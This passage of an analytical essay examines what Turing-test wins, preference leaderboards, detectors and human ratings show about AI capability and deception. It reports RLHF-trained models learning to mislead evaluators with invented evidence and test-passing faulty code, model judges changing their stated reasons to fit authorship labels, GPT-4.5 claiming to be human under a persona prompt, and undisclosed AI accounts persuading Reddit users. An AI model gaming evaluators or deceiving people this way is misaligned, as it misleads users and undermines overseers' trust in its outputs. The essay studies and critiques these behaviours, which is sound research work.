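That study supports the reply only in part, because Chakrabarty and colleagues asked readers about quality and style, not about who had written each passage. Readers may have preferred a passage even if they suspected a machine had written it. The detector's failure shows that the training removed the cues the detector relied on, but a person might have noticed others.

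New models can have the same effect without anyone aiming at a particular detector. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that a later version of Pangram flagged at most a quarter of scientific passages by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as wholly or partly AI. The researchers' own detectors also did worse on these models, but improved clearly after training on 1,150 of their passages, about 1.5% of the training data. The detectors could therefore learn the differences they had been missing from fairly few examples. If people are similar, a change in models' style would fool experts only until they had read enough of the new writing, as the mistaken-picture account predicts.

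## Quality ratings by people and by language models

Developers usually ask people which of two model answers is better, or how good an answer is on a scale, rather than whether it sounds human. They use these ratings to compare and train models. If style can mislead people about who wrote a text, it might also mislead them about how good the text is.

Some traits that make text seem human can also lower its quality ratings. Spelling and grammar mistakes helped GPT-4 pass as a person in Jones and Bergen's 2023 test, but evaluators in *Style Over Substance* (2025) rated answers that were too short or ungrammatical below answers with factual errors. A model posing as a terse, careless 19-year-old may pass a Turing test but would probably get low ratings from those evaluators.

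### Blind ratings of short stories

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, took 100 stories that people had posted on a Reddit forum in response to writing prompts. Five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, wrote 20 stories each from other prompts on the same forum. Without knowing who had written the stories, 115 people rated them from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions. A model judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, did the same. These are the average scores on four of the dimensions:

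| Dimension | People, human stories | People, machine stories | Model judge, human stories | Model judge, machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

In the people's ratings, only the differences in authenticity and elaboration were statistically significant. People rated authenticity by whether the story had a genuine, personal voice or seemed "mechanical, artificial, or copied", which is close to rating whether it sounds human. The result resembles the effect of machine text seeming more human than human text, and it comes from fairly recent models and ordinary writers rather than famous poets.

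The authenticity result is still weak evidence. Its p-value was 0.025, and in 11 independent comparisons with no real differences, the chance of at least one result that extreme is 1 − 0.975^11, or about 24%. The true figure is probably lower because the dimensions overlap. Readers also gave the machine stories higher averages on ten of the 11 dimensions, so some may have scored a story they liked a little higher on everything, including authenticity. They were also not asked who had written the stories.

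Translation is another problem. Participants could read the stories in English or Italian, and 91% of them were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who read them in Italian was judging a language model's wording of what a person wrote.

The model judge rated the machine stories higher than the human ones on every dimension, and gave all 100 of them a perfect score on six dimensions. The judge, Llama, had written none of the stories, so this seems to be a preference for machine writing in general, at least in this one judge, rather than self-preference, as Tutone and colleagues call it. On the human stories, its ratings also agreed poorly with people's, with a rank correlation of 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Some disagreement was inevitable because each story had only about two human ratings, too few for a stable average.

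People tended to give slightly higher ratings to more predictable stories, mainly among the human-written stories and hardly at all among the machine-written ones. Typicality bias would produce this pattern, but so could differences in coherence, because an amateur's least predictable story may also be the least coherent. The model judge tended to give higher originality ratings to stories that were more predictable to it, although predictability is close to the opposite of originality.

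Model judges have similar problems outside fiction. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, 2025) reports that their preferences did not correlate with measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following, and that the judges put style ahead of factual accuracy.

### From votes to scores

Many comparisons of chatbots use votes instead of ratings. On LMArena, the best-known preference leaderboard, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then has to turn votes on many different pairs into a single ranking, for which it uses the Bradley–Terry model. Each language model i gets a score R(i), and the chance that it beats model j is

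P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(j) − R(i))/400))

The best scores are those that make the actual votes most probable. Suppose model A beats model B in 60 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 60 of 100. Odds of 60 to 40 correspond to a gap of 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. If C's score is 1,000, B's is about 1,070 and A's about 1,141. Although no one has compared A with C directly, the scores predict that A would win 69% of votes against C.

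Three-party Turing tests produce the same kind of data, so we can put their results on this scale too. GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% would place it about 170 points above the people it played against. Without the instructions to adopt a persona, it won 36% of games, which would place it 100 points below them, so the instructions made a difference of about 270 points.

A score shows how often voters choose a model but not why. To separate style from the rest, LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the leaderboard, added style to the equation. With length as the only feature, it becomes

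log-odds that i beats j = strength(i) − strength(j) + γ × (length of i's answer − length of j's answer)

The value of extra length (γ) and the models' strengths are estimated together from the votes. LMSYS added similar terms for headings, bold text and lists.

In the example above, suppose that A's answers are longer than B's, and that γ implies this extra length would turn an even contest into a 55–45 win. Dividing A's odds of 1.5 by the 1.22 due to length gives 1.23, so A's lead shrinks from 70 points to about 36. A fourth model that leads B by 50 points with answers as short as B's would now rank above A. Arena, as the site is now called, reports that real rankings also shifted when the researchers controlled for length and formatting.

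In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues presented a later version that also controlled for emoji and emotional tone. Other leaderboards have adopted the method. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes one that corrects for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load.

If an answer is longer because it covers more of the question, correcting for length also subtracts some of its quality. Such corrections also miss any stylistic feature that nobody thought to include. Arena's *Sentiment Control* acknowledges that its analysis is observational, so positive answers might score well partly because they are also better answers.

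### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

When Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison reported the ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then added a correction because the model on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released. Meta's announcement had attributed the score to an "experimental chat version".

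LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the variant's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the variant's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the variant to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025).

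LMArena then tested the released model, which came 32nd. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, although most of these models had been out for some time. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks the released model 15th of 101 at the time of its release, on a capability index based on benchmark results. That is also well below second, although the two lists cover different models and their ranks are not directly comparable.

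The case shows that a developer can tune a model to voters' tastes and then advertise its ranking as that of a differently tuned model. The gap between second and 32nd place does not prove that voters were responding only to style, since Meta may have changed more than style between the two versions. To find out whether it did, researchers would need to give both versions the same tasks with known answers.

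### Whether users want a human tone

The emoticons suggest that voters like a chatbot to sound human. The largest study of the question points slightly the other way. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, scored the tone of more than 400,000 texts by asking GPT-2 how likely each was to follow "He said" or "She said" rather than "It said":

HumT = log [P("He said" or "She said", then the text) / P("It said", then the text)]

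"Hello!" scores above zero because it comes from people more often than from things, while computer code scores below zero. As a check, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky compared human and language-model answers to the same prompts, and the human answers scored higher.

In all five collections of preferences examined, people on average preferred answers with a slightly less human tone. The difference was largest in PRISM, where preferred answers were about 4% less human-like. Greetings were an exception, since users preferred a warmer reply to "hello".

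People can prefer an answer that would immediately fail a Turing test. For example, a user asked two chatbots how old they were. One replied that it was 30, and the other that it was an AI and had no physical form. The user preferred the second answer. People who know they are talking to a machine may find a human manner dishonest or needlessly wordy, and participants in a follow-up experiment complained about both.

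In that experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained a small Llama model to sound less human and had people compare its answers with the original model's. The less human version won 40% of comparisons and the original won 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. The preference in the larger collections is also small, and tone may not have caused it. Answers with a more human tone often contain pleasantries and follow-up questions, so users may have preferred the less human answers because they were more informative.

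HumT therefore counts against the idea that people generally reward machines for sounding human, but it doesn't show that they strongly dislike it. It also doesn't conflict with the Llama 4 case, because the variant's answers were longer and more formatted as well as more expressive, and voters may have liked them despite the emoticons.

### When readers know, or think they know, who wrote a text

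The story ratings and leaderboard votes were blind, but people who use a chatbot know that a machine is writing. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (2025) measured how much this knowledge matters. Haverals and Martin took 30 retellings from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They then asked 556 people and 13 language models which version better matched the intended style, and varied the authorship labels.

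| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's version | Models that chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Without labels, people slightly preferred GPT-4's versions, but this preference disappeared when they knew which versions were GPT-4's. Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. Blind ratings may therefore overstate how much readers will value machine writing in everyday use. Labels had a similar effect in the poetry and story experiments.

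The result for people may partly reflect Queneau's fame, because his name was on the label. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment on models with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and found much the same bias, but they didn't retest people.

The models also explained their choices. In 32.5% of 5,846 comparisons from a second experiment, a model chose a different text when the labels changed, and it usually changed its reasons to match. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, praised Queneau's invented science-fiction words when the text was labeled as his and called the same words excessive when it was labeled as AI. The models gave these explanations after choosing, so the explanations may not be the real reasons for the choices. Either way, an evaluator can't treat a model judge's stated reasons as independent support for its verdict.

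One exercise required a passage without the letter "e". The translation of Queneau's version follows this rule, but GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. Most people chose the passage that followed the rule, whatever its label. When the labels were correct, 12 of 31 people chose GPT-4's version, and 6 of 33 did when it was labeled as human. The models chose it 11 of 38 times when it was labeled correctly and 23 of 36 times when it was labeled as human, and some praised it for avoiding the letter. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a label has less influence when the rater can check the answer. Language models are known to be poor at spotting individual letters, so this rule was harder for them to check than for people.

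### Approval and correctness

Raters often can't check an answer so easily. Developers commonly use ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a kind of post-training. A second model learns to predict people's approval, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that this model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes answers better or only more convincing.

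They trained two small models, both now long out of date. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote computer programs. They rewarded the first for predicted approval, using either a predictor specific to the task or one based on votes from LMArena. They rewarded the second for passing two simple tests, similar to those people tended to write when checking code. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program.

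After training, evaluators approved of 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work, although its correctness hardly improved. They also accepted wrong work more often:

| Task and training signal | Wrong work accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific approval | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, LMArena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

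The trained models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test an evaluator wrote. Wen and colleagues warn that leaderboards may have the same weakness, since their voters are often anonymous and may spend only a minute on a comparison.

Researchers dispute how often ordinary training has this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that predicted approval was never given the stories. The training could therefore reward persuasive arguments but had almost no way to reward correct ones.

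When Chandna and colleagues fixed these two problems and used a newer Llama model, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they put the problems back but kept the newer model, its accuracy stayed close to chance. In the original setup, accuracy had fallen as the predicted approval rose, but this time it did not, so the original result also depended on other details. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human ratings.

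A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They say that many developers have to shorten texts, and that they withheld the stories on purpose because real evaluators don't have time to check long sources. That is a reasonable situation to study, but the 2024 paper presented its setup as standard practice without mentioning either restriction, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to what normal training does. Still, the people in the study did accept more wrong answers. The corrected experiment suggests that this happened because the source of the model's reward could not compare answers with the story, so training made the model more persuasive. When the source could make that comparison, training made the model more accurate.

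### What a rater can check

An experiment with images shows that typicality can interfere with such checks. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) made pairs of images in which the more typical one was wrong. One prompt was for a pond scene with an unspecified animal and a single small branch behind. The correct image showed a cockroach, while the wrong one showed a cat and did not follow the instruction about the branch.

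Most people picked the correct image in 82% to 91% of pairs, depending on the category. They did well because they could count the branches. CLIPScore, an older automatic measure of how well an image matches a description, picked the correct image in only 25% to 32% of pairs. This is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it seems to have given higher scores to images of familiar subjects. GPT-5 picked the correct image in 51% to 56% of pairs, but Roy and colleagues counted ties as failures, so it may simply have missed the errors and rated both images the same.

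Ratings can measure abilities whose results a rater can check in the time available. Readers can tell whether a story held their interest or an answer followed formatting instructions. They usually can't tell whether a program will handle unusual inputs, or whether an argument about a long document is faithful to it. To measure those abilities, evaluators need tasks with known answers, or raters with enough time and expertise to verify the work.

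Asking raters more specific questions does not always improve their judgments. When *Style Over Substance* had evaluators score several qualities separately, model judges became significantly better at assessing factual accuracy, but crowd workers did not. Authenticity is even harder to judge. Readers cannot tell from a story, however long they spend on it, whether its voice belongs to a real person, so Tutone's readers could only say how genuine the voice seemed.

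## What a Turing-style win shows about capability

A judge in a Turing test has no answer key and relies on impressions of two strangers. Alan Turing still thought these impressions could be evidence about a machine's intelligence.

### Turing's argument

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss. He asked instead whether a judge would be wrong as often about a machine as about a man pretending to be a woman, a question that an experiment could answer.

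Typed messages hide the machine's body and voice, which Turing thought irrelevant, but judges can ask about almost any human activity. If they still find no difference between the person and the machine, we have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. Turing compared this to an oral exam, which shows whether students understand a subject or have learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks why a sonnet mentions a summer's day rather than a winter's day, and follows up each answer.

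Passing the test is evidence of thinking, but failing is not evidence against it, because a machine might think very differently from people and fail for that reason. Slow arithmetic would similarly give away a person who pretended to be a machine.

How much a win shows about capability also depends on whether judges ask searching questions. Jones and Bergen's judges rarely tested knowledge or reasoning.

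Turing considered whether a machine might do better with some strategy other than imitating a person. He thought any such advantage was unlikely to be large, and assumed that the best strategy was to answer as a person naturally would. GPT-4.5's win rate contradicts this, since exact imitation would have won only half its games.

### Fallible judges

The philosopher Keith Gunderson parodied Turing's argument in 1964 with a game in which the judge puts a foot through a hole in a wall and guesses who stepped on it. A box that drops rocks might fool the judge as often as a person would, but its success would show very little about its abilities.

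A conversation gives a judge much more evidence, if the judge knows what to ask. In 1995, Hayes and Ford argued in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* that a machine can pass either because it is intelligent or because the judge's questions were not revealing enough. To know which questions are revealing, we need the theory of intelligence that the test was supposed to make unnecessary. They also objected that the test looks for the absence of a difference, which no experiment can establish, and that it can't measure partial success. *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* also criticises the test as all or nothing when people treat it as a definition of intelligence, and points out that Turing called it a game.

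The best reply is that researchers can measure how fallible their judges are, as Jones and Bergen did by including ELIZA, and recruit better ones. *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick* (Harnad, 1992) defends indistinguishability as a scientific criterion, and fooling a careless judge would not meet it. With a score well above 50%, researchers also don't have to prove the absence of a difference, but only because judges did respond to one.

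### A test for seagulls

*Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) describes an imaginary island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there agree to certify a machine as able to fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jets and bats all fail this test. French concluded that the Turing test similarly tests human intelligence rather than intelligence in general.

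GPT-4.5's success illustrates his complaint, because its persona knew little and used slang. Judges would recognize a model that displayed everything it knew as a machine. Turing expected machines to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, and the witness in his sample dialogue takes 30 seconds over a sum and gets it wrong by 100. When the judge asks for a sonnet, the witness says it never could write poetry. If judges accept such excuses from a persona of a bored 19-year-old, a win doesn't show that the model has any ability it declined to demonstrate.

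French argued that human quirks make the test too hard, so anything that passed a rigorous version would be intelligent. He had in mind questions that draw on associations people acquire by living, such as how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, on a scale from 0 to 10. The judge puts 50 to 100 such questions to a group of people beforehand, then picks as the human the witness whose ratings are closest to the group's averages. French thought a computer without human experience would always lose. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), he claimed that such questions could even reveal physical differences between the witnesses. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied with a simple algorithm that answered them using statistics from a large collection of text.

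If a machine can learn the average ratings from text, French's scoring rule would itself make the machine seem more human than people. Suppose people's ratings vary around each average with a standard deviation of 1, and the machine's estimates of the averages are typically off by 0.5. Over 50 questions, a person's squared distances from the averages add up to about 50, and the machine's to about 12.5. If the deviations are independent, the machine will score as more human than practically everyone because its ratings are closer to the averages than a real person's.

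### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that even perfect behaviour would not prove a machine intelligent. He imagined programmers storing a sensible reply for every conversation that could occur in a test of fixed length. The machine would just look up each reply, so the only intelligence involved would be the programmers'.

The usual reply is that nobody could build such a machine. If a judge writes just 40 words in the whole conversation and has 100 plausible choices for each, the judge could write 100^40 = 10^80 different things, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real machine must therefore produce most of its replies by some more general method. Turing made the related point that people might dismiss a recorded sonnet as an "easy contrivance" but not a machine that kept giving satisfactory answers about its sonnet.

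This reply shows that behaviour can be good evidence of intelligence in practice, if the questions are varied enough to rule out stored answers. It doesn't refute Block's claim that intelligence depends on how a machine produces its behaviour.

Philosophers still disagree about what the recent results mean. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) distinguishes people who think language models have passed the Turing test and show signs of intelligence, people who think the models have passed without being intelligent, and people who deny that the models have passed.

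### What a win rate combines

Even as a measure of how human a machine seems, the win rate depends on more than the machine. Suppose each witness makes some impression of humanness on the judge, who picks the witness with the higher value. If these impressions are independent and normally distributed, the machine wins with probability

P = Φ((μM − μH) / √(σM² + σH²))

Here μM and μH are the average impressions that the machine and the human witnesses make, and σM and σH are the standard deviations. The function Φ turns a position on the normal curve into a proportion, so it reverses the z used earlier for d′. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone introduced this kind of model in 1927. The win rate combines the machine's average, the people's average and how much both vary, as these examples show:

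| Machine's average | People's average | Machine's standard deviation | People's standard deviation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 0 | −0.87 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 69% |
| −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 36% |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 31% |

A win rate of 73% implies a gap of 0.87 standard deviations, but that gap could come from an unusually convincing machine or from unusually dull human witnesses. The win rate also depends on how much the machine's impression varies from game to game. If its average stays the same, a machine that varies less wins more often when it is ahead on average and less often when it is behind.

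The standard deviations also include random errors by the judges. If careless judging doubled both standard deviations, GPT-4.5's win rate would fall from 73% to 62% and ELIZA's would rise from 23% to 36%, even though neither program had changed. Random carelessness therefore moves scores towards 50% but never past it. To win more than half its games, a machine has to seem more human on average than the human witnesses, either because judges have a mistaken idea of how people write or because the witnesses make a poor impression.

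We also can't use the formula to work out how many people would do as well as the machine. With the same 73% win rate, about one participant in nine would be at least as convincing as GPT-4.5 if lasting differences between people account for half of the variance in the impressions they make. If those differences account for only a tenth, about one in 300 would be.

### Why win rates do not rank models by ability

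Adding a persona to GPT-4.5's instructions doubled its win rate, a gain of almost 1.4 standard deviations in the formula, but its knowledge and reasoning ability were the same under both prompts. GPT-4o without a persona won about as often as ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, so ranking the systems by win rate would wrongly suggest that these two were about equally capable.

Jones and Bergen argue that the models passed even though they needed a persona prompt, because every AI system needs some instruction and developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. This is a fair defence of what the model and prompt achieved together, but the score still does not measure the model alone.

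Rahimov and colleagues object that tests using personas, delays and slang measure strategies for deception instead of a model's unaided ability to converse. They were criticizing the online game by Jannai and colleagues, but the objection also applies to Jones and Bergen's persona. Evaluators should report results with a well-chosen persona, to show how human a model can be made to seem, and with a plain prompt, to show how well it does without that help.

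Giving every model the same prompt makes the comparison fairer, but the gap between two models can still depend on which persona the researchers chose. GPT-4.5 won far more often than LLaMa-3.1-405B with the persona, but without it LLaMa was slightly ahead, by 38% to 36%, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Scores above 50%

Rahimov and colleagues claimed that no machine should score above 50%. They were discussing Jones and Bergen's 2024 two-party test, in which GPT-4 did not outperform people. The claim is more relevant to the three-party test, where a machine and a person compete directly.

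Rahimov and colleagues also criticise that test's design. Participants switched between judging and being judged, read the instructions for both roles together, and received no quiz or bonus. Confused or inattentive judges would mostly push the score towards 50%. Unmotivated human witnesses would be a more serious problem, since they could push it above 50%. Rahimov and colleagues addressed this by giving witnesses a bonus, but the machine they tested was too weak to show whether GPT-4.5 would have kept its lead.

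A score above 50% does not mean better imitation. If we measured imitation by closeness to 50%, GPT-4.5 would do better without the persona (14 points away) than with it (23 points away). LLaMa with the persona would do best, at 56%. But that figure combines 45% among students with 65% among online workers, so a score near 50% can hide opposite results in different groups.

Jones and Bergen acknowledge that a machine that does significantly better than people might be said to fail a test of indistinguishability. They reply that some people would also beat others. This makes a high score compatible with humanlike behaviour, but it doesn't show that a machine scoring 73% imitates people better than one scoring 50%.

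The excess is more useful as evidence about judges. Jones and Bergen expect results to change quickly as people's ideas of machines change. Researchers could test this by showing the same transcripts to new judges every year, so that any change in the verdicts would have to come from the judges.

Another check follows from Hayes and Ford's reading of Turing's paper. They think he meant the judge to keep looking for the woman after the machine replaced the man, without considering that one witness might be a machine. The judge's idea of how machines write could not affect the verdict in such a game. If a persona lost its advantage there, that would suggest the advantage had come from the judges' idea of machines, although their ideas about men and women would now matter too.

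### What a win does establish

Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of "substitutability", or whether a machine can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. GPT-4.5 did so with a stranger in a typed chat of about eight messages. That takes real ability, because the model has to follow the conversation, stay in character and respond to whatever a casual questioner brings up.

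"Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test" suggests that such systems could undetectably take over parts of jobs that involve brief conversations. A win supports only part of this claim. A help desk worker has to solve the caller's problem as well as sound like a person, and none of the judges needed the witness to solve anything.

### A better design

The human witnesses need as much preparation as the machine gets. Researchers could let witnesses practise, pay them for being identified as human, recruit them from several age groups and backgrounds, and ask some of them to play the same character as the machine.

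Researchers should run some games with two human witnesses and no machine, without telling the judge. If each person plays many such games, researchers can measure how much people differ and see where the machine would fall among them. Temtsin and colleagues recommend Turing's original comparison, the game in which a man imitates a woman. That comparison measures how often a human impostor succeeds, but not how convincing ordinary people are when they are being themselves.

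Temtsin and colleagues excluded experts on machines as judges, which suits a study of whether the public would notice a substitution. Experienced judges are better for testing capability because they are more likely to find any weakness. Evaluations should report the two groups' results separately, since an average could hide that a machine fools the public but no expert.

Longer sessions give judges time to ask follow-up questions. Temtsin and colleagues estimate that about 23 minutes would be enough for 90% of games against a machine, and 44 minutes for 97% of games with a male impostor. They warn that a fixed limit lets a machine use up time with long replies. Since judges in their experiment were no more accurate in longer games, extra time may help only if judges use it to ask harder questions.

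Researchers need about 200 games to have an 80% chance of telling a true win rate of 60% from 50%. Temtsin and colleagues' 37 games would have been too few to detect a modest advantage.

Each model should play several personas, and researchers should report all the results instead of only the best one. If they select a persona, they should choose it in one set of games and measure its win rate in another, as Jones and Bergen did. Otherwise a persona can have the highest win rate by luck.

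Rahimov and colleagues would extend the test to programming, images and speech, with human specialists as the witnesses. Harder tasks would reveal more about a model's abilities, but they still shouldn't be scored by whether the judge thinks the model is human, because a model that fixed a program in seconds might lose for working faster than any person could.

A better approach is to include problems with known answers in the conversation and score both witnesses' answers separately from the judge's verdict. The model should also attempt the same problems under plain instructions. If it solves a problem there but claims in character to be bad at maths, the evaluator knows that the ignorance is part of the persona.

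## What a Turing-style win shows about deceptiveness

A model that can solve a maths problem but claims in character to be bad at maths tells the judge something false. GPT-4.5 did the same whenever it claimed to be human. Jones and Bergen accordingly call the Turing test "an exacting measure of a model's ability to deceive people". But people who worry about deceptive AI usually also want to know whether a model would deceive them without being told to.

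### What counts as deception

The simplest definition of deception, causing people to believe something false, is too broad. Cynthia Clay, the human witness in the first Loebner Prize contest, led judges to believe she was a machine by answering their questions about Shakespeare well, but nobody would say she deceived them.

Philosophers traditionally define a lie more narrowly, as saying something you believe is false because you intend the listener to believe it. Clay did not lie in that sense, but the definition is hard to apply to language models because researchers disagree about whether models have beliefs or intentions. *AI Deception* (Park et al., 2023) offers a definition of deception meant to work whether or not they do. Under its definition, an AI system deceives if it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. The system needn't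 aim to create false beliefs, but they can't be a coincidence.

A different survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), still treats the concept as an open question. It also sets intentions aside, but requires the receiver to act on the false belief in a way that benefits the AI system. This condition is hard to apply to the Turing test, since a wrong verdict benefits GPT-4.5 only if reaching the goal in its prompt counts as a benefit.

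Under any of these definitions, calling a model "deceptive" can mean three things, and one can be true without the others. Its text may mislead people by accident, as ELIZA's did when judges took its rudeness as a sign that it was human. It may be able to mislead people when told to. Or it may tend to mislead them without being asked.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) also distinguishes the ability to deceive from the inclination to do so, and traces safety risks to inclination. But ability matters too, because a fraudster can use an obedient model to deceive people even if the model has no inclination to deceive.

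### The case for the test as a measure of deception

Judges in a three-party test know that one of the two witnesses is a machine, so the machine faces more suspicion than an impostor usually does in ordinary life. It has to keep up a false identity for several minutes while a stranger asks whatever they like. In about a fifth of Jones and Bergen's games, the judge asked outright whether the witness was human. The software gave each model a name, an American city and a list of languages before the game, and the judge could ask about any of these.

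At least some of the skill belongs to the model, since GPT-4.5 did far better than LLaMa-3.1-405B with the same persona prompt.

To win, the machine must be able to deceive the judges, even though their consent makes the deception harmless. They agreed to play a game in which someone would try to fool them, much as poker players agree to bluffing.

### Who does the deceiving?

Text can mislead readers even when its writer has no strategy for misleading them. Jakesch and colleagues used a simple classifier to select machine-written profiles, and readers called the selected profiles human more often than profiles written by people. The models that wrote them weren't trying to pass a test. Discarding most of GPT-2's profiles made the remaining ones more likely to be judged human but didn't change GPT-2, so judges' verdicts don't measure how deceptive the writer is.

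In Jones and Bergen's test, people supplied part of the models' strategy. Models given only the goal of passing mostly lost. The persona prompt added specific instructions, such as never ending a sentence with a full stop, leaving out apostrophes, and keeping most answers under five words. It allowed slang such as "ngl", but not in every other word, and described a character who doesn't try very hard to seem human.

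The software also imitated typing with a delay that the model had no part in devising. It held back each message by about 0.3 seconds per character, so a 30-character reply took around ten seconds.

It hardly matters to a fraudster whether the skill lies with the model or with the prompt's author, because a fraudster can write a prompt too. It matters more if we want to know whether a model could work out how to deceive people on its own.

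Scores with the plain prompt are better evidence on that point, and they are mixed. The students usually detected GPT-4.5 and LLaMa, but the online workers didn't reliably do so. ChatGPT 5.2 matched people in the Finnish experiment using instructions it had mostly written itself, so newer models may be able to supply the strategy as well.

A Turing-style win is evidence that a model, with its prompt and software, can mislead people when instructed to. The evidence covers only one lie, the claim to be human, told to a stranger in a short typed chat. It is not evidence that the model is inclined to deceive, because the researchers asked for the lie.

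A low score isn't a sign of honesty either. A machine may lose because it lies badly or because the judge asks good questions. A model that always admitted to being an AI would lose nearly every game too, so its win rate would be close to that of a model that lies badly.

### Readers who aren't looking for a machine

Most people who read a message haven't been warned that a machine may have written it. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a friend's thank-you note, a nanny's application, a cover letter or a colleague's feedback. ChatGPT-4o had written all four, with light editing. Participants rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and trustworthiness, and the researchers standardised and averaged the ratings.

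| What readers knew about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about who or what wrote it | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it without AI | 0.39 |
| Either Alex or an AI might have written it | 0.13 |
| An AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

Zhu and Molnar assume that an uncertain reader's impression is a weighted average of the impressions they would form if they knew the source. This lets them estimate how likely readers thought it was that an AI had written the email:

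p(AI) = (impression if human − impression if uncertain) / (impression if human − impression if AI)

This formula gives a suspicion of about 19% for readers who knew that the source was uncertain. Readers who knew nothing about authorship rated Alex as highly as those who believed Alex had written the email. Within the margin of error, their average could be at most 0.08 lower, which would mean a suspicion of about 6%. Yet 46% of participants had themselves used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks.

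Readers were never asked who wrote the email, so their suspicion is inferred from their ratings. Zhu and Molnar point out that people may give a sender the benefit of the doubt because a false accusation could do more harm than being naive. The 19% could therefore understate readers' suspicion. The experiment also had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show that machine text seemed more human than human text.

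The researchers published the work in 2026 with a second experiment on 654 people, which Dolan describes in *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (2026). It used text messages, a social media post and a dating profile. Participants again showed no sign of suspicion unless the researchers raised the possibility of AI, and even heavy users of AI were no more suspicious than other participants. All the situations were imaginary, however, and Molnar notes in Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written* that people in some settings, such as universities, may already be on their guard.

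These emails show how text can mislead even when the model that wrote it isn't deceptive. ChatGPT wrote what someone had asked for. If a real sender passed off such a message as their own work, the sender would be the one deceiving the reader.

### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The researchers used AI-run accounts to reply without telling anyone.

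According to the researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), some replies were based only on the post. Others also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their posting history. A third set came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas.

| Source of the reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
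| AI with the poster's guessed characteristics | 18% |
| AI with only the post | 17% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Ordinary users | 3% |

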